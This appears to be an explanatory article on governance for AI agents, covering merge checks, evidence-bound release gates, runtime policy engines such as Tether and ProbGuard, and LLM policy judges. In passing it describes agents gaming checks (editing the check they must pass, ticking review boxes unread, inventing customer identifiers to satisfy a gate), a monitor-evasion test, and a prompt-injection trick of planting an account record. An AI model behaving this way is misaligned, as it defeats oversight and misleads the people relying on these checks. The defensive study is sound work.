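A grader often gains access to the reasoning because somebody changed a line of code, so the developer can catch many of these errors when the change is merged, long before a training run. *Shift-Left Governance for AI Agents*, by the Microsoft contributor mosiddi (2026), describes a series of such checks built for the Agent Governance Toolkit.

The earliest check is a hook, a small program that runs on a developer's own machine when they try to commit a change. The toolkit's hooks can reject malformed policy files, passwords and other secrets, unfinished code, and cryptographic code outside the modules meant for it. They give quick feedback but are easy to avoid, because a contributor may never have installed them or may edit the file on the project's website. The project therefore repeats many of the checks on its server when somebody opens a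 merge request.

The server also runs automated tests and analyses that need more computation, such as CodeQL, which follows data through a program instead of only searching the text for suspicious patterns. The project makes its main branch a protected branch, so the hosting service blocks merging until the required checks pass.

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a grader that marks some correct answers wrong because they leave out the units. The agent notices that the units appear earlier in the model's output and makes this change:

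```python
# before
reward = grader(task, output.answer)

# after
reward = grader(task, output.full_text)
```

The change breaks the reasoning rule because the full text includes the reasoning, even though the word "reasoning" does not appear in the new line. The project wrote its own analysis, which fails if data can travel from the reasoning to the reward. In its second attempt, the agent passes the answer and a separate list of units, which the model must now include in its final output.

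| Check | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Local hook for secrets and commit messages | Pass | Pass |
| Automated tests of the grader | Pass | Pass |
| Custom analysis of data flow | Fail | Pass |
| Protected branch | Refuses the merge | Allows the merge |

The automated tests pass the first attempt because the grader now marks the answers correctly. Only a check written for the reasoning rule finds the fault. Even that check might fail to trace the text if one program saved it to a file and another read it back, so the developer would still need the test before the run.

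The project must also prevent the agent from weakening the analysis to get its change through. If the merge request can edit the check it must pass, the first attempt can pass with one extra line. The server should therefore take its checks from a version the agent cannot change, and require a person to approve edits to them. Honest mistakes in the rules are also dangerous. mosiddi gives the example of a typo in a policy file that silently disables every deny rule.

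Projects usually skip checks that do not concern the files in a change. If the protected branch requires a check and the server skips it, the merge can get stuck. The toolkit solves this by having the branch require only one final job, which always runs and passes if no other job has failed, even if some were skipped. But if the project has listed the wrong files for the data-flow analysis, the server will skip the analysis on a change that needs it, and the final job will still pass as if the analysis did not apply.

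Another gate in the toolkit requires the author of a merge request to complete a checklist on security, privacy, legal and other reviews. The gate reports missing sections and counts the ticked boxes. It checks only the author's attestation, so an agent that ticks every box without doing the reviews will pass.

The article also shows how easily people overlook such rules. One of its checks flags any workflow that refers to an outside component by branch name, because whoever controls the branch can change the component later. Several of the article's own sample workflows refer to Microsoft's components this way.

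### Matching the evidence to the release

The version that reaches users may not be the one that passed the merge checks. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, sets out what evidence should be required to show before a pipeline merges, deploys or releases a change. A genuine test report may cover an earlier version of the code, and a genuine approval may rest on a policy that has since changed. Even an up-to-date security scan doesn't show that the product does what its users need.

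In Koch's design, each piece of evidence includes a digest of the version it concerns and a digest of the policy in force when the evidence was collected. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from the contents, so changing a single character produces a different one. The organisation freezes its requirements and policy before verification begins, so an agent that fails a test can't relax the criteria to pass.

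The organisation also keeps a profile of each source of evidence, listing the properties that the source can establish. A test runner can establish that the tests passed, but not that a person with the right authority approved the release. For a piece of evidence e, the gate trusts only

TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e)),

where properties(e) are the properties that the evidence claims to establish and Cap(source(e)) are those in the source's profile. In the strict version, the gate rejects the evidence entirely if it claims anything outside the profile.

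A claim c, such as "this version is ready for release", requires a set of properties Req(c). The evidence is sufficient only if

Req(c) ⊆ ⋃ TrustedProps(e), taken over all passing evidence e that supports c.

Every required property must appear among the trusted properties of at least one piece of passing evidence. The same claim must also have no failed or erroneous results, since otherwise one successful test could hide an unsuccessful one.

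Suppose a company allows a release only if the tests passed, a scan found no serious vulnerability, and the release manager approved. An agent finishes its work in commit a41f, and the tests pass. The agent then makes a small correction in commit 9c07. The scanner and the release manager examine the corrected version, and the company wants to release it.

| Evidence | Commit | Trusted property |
|---|---|---|
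| Test report | a41f | Tests passed |
| Security scan | 9c07 | No serious vulnerability found |
| Release manager's approval | 9c07 | Approved |

Together, the three pieces of evidence cover all three properties, so the set-inclusion condition holds. A pipeline that only looked for three green ticks would release the software. Koch's gate also requires each digest to match the version being released, which excludes the test report. The remaining evidence covers only the scan and the approval:

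{tests passed, no serious vulnerability, approved} ⊄ {no serious vulnerability, approved}.

The gate therefore blocks the release until somebody runs the tests on 9c07. Releasing a41f instead would not help, because the company has neither scanned nor approved that version.

A policy change can cause the same kind of mismatch. If the release manager approved 9c07 under version 3 of the release policy, and version 4 now requires a check of software licences, the old approval no longer counts. Immediately before the release, Koch also has the gate compare the digests again and confirm that nobody has revoked the approval. Otherwise someone could add another commit between the approval and the release. An approval works only once and only for the action it names.

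Repeating every check after every change would be slow, so each piece of evidence comes with a list of the changes that would invalidate it. For example, replacing the language model that reviewed the code invalidates its review but not a signed record of how the code was built. If the list may be incomplete, the organisation repeats more of the checks. The organisation also decides how independent each check must be, from an agent checking its own work to a review by a separate organisation. Asking a second model, or the same model with a different prompt, does not count as review by an independent authority. A waiver can cover an unmet requirement, but the gate then records "waived" instead of "pass".

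The same applies to a trained model. If a developer wants evidence before release that no grader could read the model's reasoning, the evidence has to be about the training run that produced that model. A clean scan of an earlier run does not cover graders added or changed since.

Koch's model is a design, and nobody has shown that it works better than ordinary practice in production. The accompanying software applies the definitions consistently to prepared cases, including negative ones. These tests do not measure how many bad releases the gate would stop, how many good ones it would block, or how much time it would take. Koch proposes a field study to find out. The design also can't correct a bad requirement or detect an authorised person who approves dishonestly.

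Koch surveyed products and research up to September 2026 and found tools for nearly every part of the design, but no documented system that combined them all. In their review, Nirujan and colleagues similarly found that existing mechanisms usually cover isolated parts of the process and rarely connect technical records with human accountability and evidence of compliance.

### Signed build records

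Two open standards already provide some of the evidence that this design needs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) includes a format for recording which system built a piece of software, from what source, and with which settings and dependencies. The in-toto framework covers verifiable statements about any step in producing software, such as a test or a review. The builder cryptographically signs the SLSA record, so a release gate can check who issued it, whether anyone has altered it, and whether its digest matches the file about to be released. The Agent Governance Toolkit creates an SLSA record for each release that links the release to its source commit and build environment. Koch points out that such a record can establish where software came from, but not whether it is safe or meets its requirements. If the agent's first attempt at repairing the grader had been merged,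 the build system would have produced a valid signed record of it.

### Automatic thresholds and human decisions

Once the evidence matches the release, a person or a program has to decide whether the results are good enough. For ordinary software, a program often decides. The toolkit's dependency check, for example, fails when a change introduces a component with a known vulnerability of at least "moderate" severity. Such a threshold is predictable, and a project team can't quietly ignore it when a deadline is close.

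Thresholds are harder to justify for the behaviour of a trained model. Suppose a developer allows deceptive answers in at most 1% of 1,000 test cases. A model that deceives in 9 cases passes and one that deceives in 11 fails, even though the 95% confidence intervals for their true rates overlap heavily, at roughly 0.5% to 1.7% and 0.6% to 2.0%. The difference in scores is therefore hardly any reason to prefer the first model. The result also depends on whether the test cases resemble real use and whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

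Developers therefore leave many of these decisions to people, who may have to decide while still unsure about the evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 applies a threshold called CB-2, which a model reaches if it can functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of this threshold. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version.

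In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because recent disclosures about how models behaved during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. A release gate with fixed thresholds would have accounted for those incidents only if somebody had first added a test based on them or changed a threshold.

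## Checks on the actions of running agents

A release gate checks one version of an agent, but the agent chooses its actions later, in situations the release tests may not have covered. A live gate can block an action when the agent proposes it.

### One tool call from proposal to verdict

Suppose a customer-service agent is handling a complaint about a broken heater. It has read the customer's record and proposes to email a summary to a repair firm. The proposed tool call consists of the tool's name, `send_email`, and its arguments: the recipient, the text and any attachment. The company's personal-data rule allows the email only if the firm is an approved recipient or the text contains no personal data.

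The software that runs the agent's tools holds the call and passes it to a policy engine. Rereading the whole trace at every step would be slow, so Kaptein and colleagues have the engine keep a short summary of each session. The summary might include the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has approved anything, and how many steps the agent has taken. In this case, the summary shows that the agent has read a customer record.

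The engine then evaluates the rules and can't allow the call as it stands, because the summary contains personal data and the repair firm is not on the approved list. It can refuse the call, hold it for a person's approval, or return a hint such as "remove the customer's name and address" so that the agent proposes a different email.

Some systems change the call itself. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, describes Agent-C, which works while the model is writing a call and rules out any continuation that would break a rule about the order of actions. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose in tests from 83.7% to 100%, and its score for useful work from 66.1% to 70.6%.

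Finally, the engine logs the call, the session summary, the verdict and the version of the rules in force. Kaptein and colleagues require rules to be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same verdict, so an auditor can reproduce any decision from the log. The log contains the same personal data that the rule protects, so the company has to restrict access to it.

The company must also decide what happens when the engine fails. Kaptein and colleagues recommend blocking every call until it recovers, at least where regulators require guarantees. One fault can then stop all the company's agents.

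### Why the engine sits outside the agent

Many developers put checks in the agent's own code. An agent that can write and run programs could, in principle, write one that skips those checks. The organisation also can't audit or update such checks separately from the agent.

An external engine solves this only if no call can run without its approval. If the agent is responsible for consulting the engine before acting, it will act unchecked whenever it fails to do so. Kaptein and colleagues describe a commercial engine from Kyvvu, a company where two of the three authors work. Agents built with common frameworks send this engine each proposed step and wait for a decision, so the engine's guarantee holds only if the framework submits every step.

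Even an engine that agents cannot bypass can check only the actions that reach it. An agent that can run code can send data without calling `send_email`, so a gate on that tool would not stop this. The agent might also run a script that reads fifty files and uploads one of them, which the engine would treat as a single "run script" action. Kaptein and colleagues suggest barring high-risk agents from running code, or confining the code to an environment that reports each operation as a separate step. If the agent belongs to an outside service that provides only logs, the organisation can audit its actions but not prevent them.

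### Rules on a single call

The simplest engine keeps no record of the session. It may have a list of the tools each agent is allowed to use and block calls to any others. Rules in a policy language such as Cedar can also check a call's arguments, for example to block any single payment above €1,000.

The engine can check some rules before the task begins. Kaptein and colleagues have it block an agent from starting if the agent has no registered owner or purpose, or if its code no longer matches a fingerprint taken at registration. These checks add no delay to individual steps.

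Tests of AgentSpec, a language for writing runtime rules that mostly concern the current action, provide some of the first evidence that such checks work. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and every hazardous action by household agents, and it achieved full compliance in driving tests. Each rule took milliseconds to evaluate. The survey rates the study's risk of bias as moderate because the study used selected test cases and nobody has independently repeated it.

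### Rules on the session's path

An engine that remembers earlier steps can give the same call different verdicts at different times. Kaptein and colleagues write each rule j as a function:

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent, Pᵢ is the list of its actions so far, s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. A permission list is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action.

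Most rules return 0 or 1, but some return a fraction. A rule against leaks, for instance, might divide the highest sensitivity level the agent has read by the top of the scale. After the agent reads data at level 3 of 5, every message it proposes to send outside the company scores 0.6. The engine combines the scores of all the rules into one:

v = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ)

If the leak rule gives 0.6 and another rule gives 0.3, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72. The company chooses the scores at which the engine refers the action to a person or blocks it.

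This formula treats the rules as independent, so two rules that react to the same fact count it twice. Low scores also add up, so ten rules that each return 0.07 give a combined score of 0.52, which may be enough to block an action that no single rule would block. Kyvvu's scores express how serious a concern is, and nobody has yet calibrated them against actual violations. Kaptein and colleagues therefore advise companies to first run each new rule without enforcing it and study which actions it would have blocked.

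An information barrier shows what the session's history adds. A bank that both advises on mergers and trades shares must keep confidential deals away from its traders. In Kaptein and colleagues' version of the rule, an agent that has read data from one side may not touch the other. That is too strict for an agent that writes reports for the compliance department and needs both. The bank could let this agent read both sides, but then allow it to send messages only to compliance staff:

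π = 1 if s\* is a message to anyone outside compliance and the agent has read both sides; otherwise π = 0.

The engine needs two flags, "deal" and "trading":

| Step | Proposed action | Flags before | Score | Decision | Flags after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the file on a planned merger | None | 0 | Allow | Deal |
| 2 | Email a progress note to the merger team | Deal | 0 | Allow | Deal |
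| 3 | Read the trading desk's positions | Deal | 0 | Allow | Deal, trading |
| 4 | Email a progress note to the merger team | Deal, trading | 1 | Block | Deal, trading |
| 5 | Email the report to compliance | Deal, trading | 0 | Allow | Deal, trading |

The emails at steps 2 and 4 could be identical, so an engine without memory would have to treat them the same. The flags record what the agent has read, not what it writes, so the engine blocks step 4 even if the note doesn't mention trading. The stricter rule would have stopped the agent at step 3.

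If a second agent reads the trading positions and sends the first a summary, neither agent's history contains both reads. To detect the combination, the engine must use the shared record Σ and copy the flags whenever one agent passes work to another. Kyvvu's engine updates its shared record after a short delay, so it may miss a violation when many agents act at once.

### Following data through shell commands

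Session flags are coarse, and a script that performs many actions can still look like one. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that addresses both problems. It runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds its network traffic at a proxy. From these records, it infers which of eleven kinds of action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", the command performed. If the rules permit everything the command did, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them. It forwards or drops each network request as the command makes it.

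Tether also attaches a sensitivity label to every file. Suppose an agent may read a company's server inventory, labelled "sensitive", and may upload a status report, labelled "public", to an outside website. The upload rule is:

allow upload(file, site) only if label(file) ≤ public.

Tether allows the agent to upload the report. It then allows the agent to copy the inventory over the report, but changes the report's label to "sensitive". When the agent repeats its original upload command, Tether refuses it. Tether still refuses the upload if the agent copies the inventory through several temporary files, because each copy keeps the label.

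Tether can't observe what a program does with data in memory. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether therefore treats the second file as containing data from the first. This conservative analysis wrongly blocks some actions to avoid missing violations.

The researchers wrote their 24 rules in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that seven properties hold for every permitted sequence of actions. One is that data labelled "secret" never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start. The proofs assume that Tether has correctly inferred what each command did. Early versions sometimes got this wrong, partly because they did not track hard links, which give one file a second name. An AI attacker instructed to get past the monitor succeeded 40% of the time at first. After two rounds of fixes it never succeeded, though the test covered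 only ten tasks.

In their main evaluation, Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command. They replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. In some runs, the agent pursued a harmful side task alongside its real one.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
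| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's rules as text | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts because it couldn't recognise them from the command alone. When given Tether's rules as text, it blocked fewer harmless runs than Tether but missed about one attack in nine.

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action, and the researchers had refined the rules by testing them on runs from the same benchmarks. Among the other runs they could replay, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required a judgement about content, such as whether a permitted code change was malicious. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involved background processes or databases, which Tether can block or refer to the user but can't yet analyse. The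 researchers also report that tracing slowed their experiments significantly, but they give no figure.

Of the 74 false blocks, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files and seven from contact with undeclared websites. Sistla and colleagues think Tether was right to flag these 57. The other 17 came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk, which opens secret files whether or not the agent is looking for their contents.

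Even a low rate of false blocks becomes a burden when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 contains an attack, 10,000 runs include ten with attacks and 9,990 harmless ones. At its measured rates, Tether would block all ten attacks and about 470 harmless runs, so 98% of its blocks would be false.

### When a record of the past helps

An engine can use the session's history only if the trace records the relevant events. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing program that checks rules about the order and timing of events. Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant text in emails or other data to hijack an agent.

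The initial rule set had five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action: deleting something, disabling a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. The rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks through GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. The user in AgentDojo gives one instruction and never speaks again, so the trace can never contain an approval. The payment rule therefore flagged every payment, and a list of risky keywords would have given the same verdicts as the five rules.

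The formal rules did little better on R-Judge, a collection of agent records in which the harm often lies in the text itself, such as bad advice. They flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones.

Using payment history reduced false alarms when the trace contained it. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a legitimate payment usually goes to someone already in the account's records, while the attacker's account number appears only in the planted text. Flagging only payments to unknown recipients, instead of every payment, reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. This comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but recordings from other models showed the same pattern, with 75 fewer false alarms in 700 harmless runs.

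This rule created a new weakness. When the researchers planted one line formatted like an account record, the attacker became a "known" recipient, and 94% of the payments the rule had flagged now passed. They fixed this by trusting a recipient only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. The planted line then had no effect, and the rule's detection and false-alarm rates did not change. An attacker who could alter the database behind the lookup would still succeed.

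Kekatos and colleagues did not re-run the agents, so their false-alarm rates measure how often a gate would have interrupted harmless work, but not how many tasks would have failed as a result.

### Forecasting a violation

Some violations are hard to prevent at the last step. For example, if a household robot may not leave a lit stove unattended for more than ten minutes, a monitor that reacts at the tenth minute is too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates the risk of a violation earlier.

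ProbGuard first reduces each moment in a set of recorded runs to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It then counts how often each combination of facts follows another. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the next recorded state was "stove on" 31 times, so the estimated probability of that change is 31/184, or about 17%. The resulting table of probabilities is a Markov chain. From it, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards, and it intervenes if

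P(safe from now on) < θ,

where θ is a threshold the user chooses. With a threshold of 0.9, a forecast of 0.86 triggers an intervention although nothing unsafe has happened yet.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. The two interventions they tested were stopping the agent and adding a warning to its prompt.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
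|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the 0.9 threshold prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but also most of the useful work. Warning the agent instead preserved four-fifths of the completed tasks and reduced unsafe runs by about two-thirds. A warning arrives at a useful moment, but the agent can ignore it like any written instruction, so it can't guarantee that a run is safe.

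The calculation took about 430 milliseconds per decision. Computing the probabilities in advance cut this to under 50 milliseconds for models with up to 32 states, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to choose an action.

Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator whose software does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of violations 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before they occurred. At 0.7, the longest warning rose to 38.66 seconds, but this has little practical value because ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

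The accuracy of the forecasts depends on the number of recordings and the choice of facts. Wang and colleagues used 30 recordings per task, but by their own analysis they needed between 530 and about 100,000 to guarantee the accuracy of the household forecasts. The method also assumes that the future depends only on the current facts. For example, if the robot is more likely to forget the stove after an interruption, and no fact records interruptions, the forecast will be too optimistic.

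### What large vendors ship

Vendors have moved quickly from rules that check single calls towards engines that also take some earlier calls into account. In August 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced Dogwood, which extends Cedar with rules about the order of past tool calls, so a company can require one call to come before another. In October, AWS added Strands Box, an isolated environment that applies Dogwood's rules to an agent's shell commands, Python code and network traffic. NVIDIA's OpenShell confines an agent to permitted files and network addresses, but checks each action without regard to earlier ones. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also checks calls one at a time.

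Sistla and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, a competitor of AWS, point out two limits of the AWS products. Dogwood logs events but doesn't label files, so its rules can follow data only through a fixed number of copies. Strands Box has its own restricted shell and can't run arbitrary Linux programs, so the researchers couldn't test it on their benchmarks.

Anthropic and OpenAI use language models to check the actions of their coding agents. Anthropic does this in Claude Code's Auto Mode, and OpenAI does it in Codex's Auto-review, where a second model reviews proposed actions. Unlike fixed rules, these models can take the user's intent into account, but their decisions can vary between runs.

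### Safe actions and safe tasks

Blocking a forbidden action leaves the task unfinished, and the agent may look for another way to do it. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences in 2,970 simulated customer-service runs for an airline and a shop, using two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In some runs, a verifier checked each action against rules such as confirming the customer's identity before changing an order. The verifier was the same model with a different prompt.

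Their main measure is the safe success rate, the share of runs that reach the goal without breaking a rule:

SSR = (1/n) Σ successᵢ × (1 − violationᵢ),

where successᵢ and violationᵢ are each 0 or 1 for run i. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, a figure that the paper also gives as a share of runs. Yet the safe success rate was below 5% in most settings. After a block, at best 21% of runs went on to succeed, and in complex shop tasks almost none did. Planning and checking also multiplied the number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, by between 2.0 and 2.8.

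Most violations by the better-performing agents involved invented customer identifiers. If the gate blocks an order change because the agent has not looked up the customer, the agent may make up an identifier, perform the lookup and try again. The trace then contains the required step, although the customer never proved who they were. Sah and colleagues propose a stricter gate that accepts an identifier only if it came from the customer or the company's records. This resembles the fix that Kekatos and colleagues found for planted account details.

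*Toward Safe LLM Agents* treats this as the most important finding on enforcement, but gives it its lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single study. Caution is justified because the verifier was not a true gate: after three rejected attempts, it let the agent's last proposal through. Small models may also have had little chance of completing these tasks properly under any arrangement. Agent-C's results point the other way, perhaps because it guides the model to a permitted action, whereas the verifier only rejects forbidden ones.

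A task can also go wrong when every action that runs is permitted. If an airline's agent cancels a customer's flight and the gate then blocks the replacement because it costs too much, no rule has been broken but the customer has no flight. The airline can prevent this with a rule that the agent may not cancel the old booking until the new one is confirmed.

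## Using language models to judge rules that need interpretation

The policy engine in the heater example had to determine whether an email contained personal data, which pattern matching alone can't do reliably. An organisation can give such questions to a model judge, a language model or classifier that decides whether an action breaks a rule that needs interpretation. Ray's proof that a gate can exactly enforce this rule assumes reliable answers, which a judge doesn't give. The organisation therefore needs to know how often the judge misses violations and how often it flags permitted actions.

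### From a written policy to a judge

Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, build judges from documents that a software team has already written, such as product requirements, technical designs and the prompts in an application's code. A language model copies, word for word, each sentence that sets a security rule and sorts the rules into four groups: inputs the application should accept, inputs it should reject, outputs it should produce and outputs it must not produce. A second model call checks each rule and its group. Another pass searches the documents for examples that follow or break each rule, and is not allowed to invent any. The result is a tree of rules, each linked to its source sentence.

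The system turns the tree into two prompts, one for judging inputs and one for judging outputs. Each prompt contains the rules with their examples and an instruction for a model to return a verdict and a one-sentence reason. Ordinary software converts the verdict into "allow", "block" or "alert". Before any of this goes live, security engineers approve the prompts, ask for changes, or reject them and have the source documents corrected.

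One of the prompts is for a human-resources application that may process support tickets only if they contain no personal data. Its example of a violation includes an employee's name, staff number and email address, and a child's date of birth. Even with examples, the rule needs some interpretation. The prompt lists email addresses as personal data, yet a table of sample verdicts allows a message containing "sample@gmail.com", presumably because the address looks like a placeholder.

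Kholkar and Ahuja tested the method on this application and on one for a security operations centre. OpenAI's o1 found 53.3% of the rules that engineers had identified in the first set of documents and 19.4% in the second. No other model found more than 17.8% in either. Missing so many rules is a serious weakness, because an engineer who reviews a finished prompt may not notice that a rule is missing.

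The judges did better than the extraction. GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 68% to 73% of the test cases, with 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each application. Kholkar and Ahuja consider this good enough for a first line of defence, but they report only overall accuracy, which doesn't show how many violations the judge would miss.

### How accurate newer judges are

GPT-4o is now an old model, and judges published in 2026 score higher. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a judge that screens what developers type to coding agents for content such as passwords, personal data and confidential business information. Its policy is a 106-line plain text file. On 927 test prompts, it blocked 96.5% of the violations and 3.0% of the compliant prompts. With the same policy file, three other models blocked between 64.1% and 89.7% of violations, so a company that changes the model has to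 test the judge again.

The judge missed prompts that referred to a secret without quoting it, and some that contained several partial details that were sensitive only when combined. It also wrongly blocked general questions about how to replace access keys. All the test prompts were synthetic because real logs are too sensitive to share.

*Jev-Guard* (2026) presents a judge that selects the relevant branch of an editable policy tree, then classifies the action under that branch. The judge chose the right branch in 93.10% of cases. In a test on 7,033 cases, it gave the right safety verdict in 93.72%. Both steps took 240 milliseconds in total on average, which is fast enough to run before most tool calls.

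Long policies are much harder. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 1,000 chatbot conversations with three policies and asked models to list exactly which rules the conversation broke. The first policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third has a similar structure but uses invented concepts that could not have appeared in any model's training data. The table shows how often two models found the exact set of broken rules.

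| Model | Method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | Whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This measure is strict because a conversation breaks about six rules on average and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. The second model, which OpenAI designed for applying written policies, could hardly handle exceptions until the researchers gave it one rule at a time, together with the parts of the policy that affect that rule. Splitting a policy into atomic rules therefore helps a judge as well as an ordinary checker. A common error was to match a keyword without checking who said it or whether the speaker was denying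 it. Another was to apply an exception whose conditions the conversation did not meet.

### Splitting the personal-data rule

For the personal-data rule, a program can look up whether the recipient is on the approved list. The gate needs a judge only when the recipient is not approved, to decide whether the email contains personal data.

| Recipient | Content of the email | On the list? | Judge's verdict | Decision |
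|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | The customer's name, address and complaint | Yes | Not needed | Allow |
| Firm B | A question about what fault code E4 means | No | No personal data | Allow |
| Firm B | The customer's name and address | No | Personal data | Block |
| Firm B | "The heater belongs to the nurse above the bakery" | No | Undetermined | Hold |

The last email doesn't name anyone, but a local repair firm may know who lives above the bakery. The judge can't determine from the text whether the firm knows, so the gate holds the email for a person to decide.

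The judge can err in either direction. The gate's miss rate is the share of violations that it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of compliant actions that it stops:

β = P(allow | violation), α = P(block | compliant).

### Why most blocks can be wrong

The miss rate is a share of violations, while the false-block rate is a share of compliant actions, so most blocks can be wrong when violations are rare, as with Tether. Suppose an agent sends 100,000 emails and 0.1% of them break the rule. If the gate misses 10% of violations and falsely blocks 2% of compliant emails, it correctly blocks 90 emails and wrongly blocks 1,998.

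| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Compliant emails | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 blocks are correct, or about 4%. In general, if a share q of all actions are violations, the share of blocks that are correct is

q(1 − β) / [q(1 − β) + (1 − q)α].

Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem, because this gate gives the right verdict on 98.0% of emails, while a gate that allowed every email would be right on 99.9%. For half of this gate's blocks to be correct at the same miss rate, its false-block rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%.

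Checking the recipient list first can help more than using a moderately better judge. If 90,000 of the emails go to approved recipients, the judge examines only the other 10,000, which include all 100 violations. At the same error rates, it blocks 90 violations and 198 compliant emails, so 31% of its blocks are correct.

About 40% of the prompts in Park and colleagues' main test were violations, and 95% of the judge's blocks were correct. If one prompt in 1,000 were a violation, only about 3% of its blocks would be correct.

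### The best possible trade-off

Many judges can return a score, such as a number from 0 to 100 for how likely an email is to break the rule. The gate blocks every email that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. Ray shows that there is a best trade-off between the two, which no further processing of the same information can improve.

Suppose a judge returns only three scores:

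| Score | Share of violations | Share of compliant emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| Medium | 30% | 8% | 3.75 |
| Low | 10% | 90% | 0.11 |

The ratio measures how many percentage points of violations the gate catches for each percentage point of compliant emails it blocks, so the gate should block the high scores first. Blocking only those misses 40% of violations and blocks 2% of compliant emails, while blocking the medium scores as well makes both rates 10%. Blocking a random portion of the medium scores gives rates in between. Any other rule would block some emails with a lower ratio in place of emails with a higher one, so it would block more compliant emails to catch the same number of violations. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics.

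Developers often try to improve a judge by adding a wrapper of extra logic around it. A wrapper that uses only the judge's score can't improve on this trade-off, because it can't distinguish a violation from a compliant email with the same score. A second judge's score or the agent's trace can help by adding new information.

New information helps only if the judge can use it. Ray prepared 123 pairs of cases with the same tool call and instruction. In one case of each pair, the instruction came from the user, who had authority to give it, and in the other it came from text that a tool had returned. A judge that sees only the call cannot distinguish the two cases. When told the instruction's source, a model with seven billion parameters gave the unauthorised case a higher score in 116 pairs. A model with three billion parameters did so in only 15 pairs and gave both cases the same score in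 the other 108.

### Twenty-three judges on the same cases

Ray also compared 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals. Ray measured each judge by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen compliant case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

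The judges scored between 0.660 and 0.858. Ray had chosen Google's fairly small Gemma-2-9B as the reference in advance. It scored 0.813, and no other judge did significantly better. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones. The judges may still differ in quality, because with so few violations the test could typically detect only differences of about 0.10 or more. The judges also saw each instruction without the trace around it, and some attackers' goals look harmless on their own.

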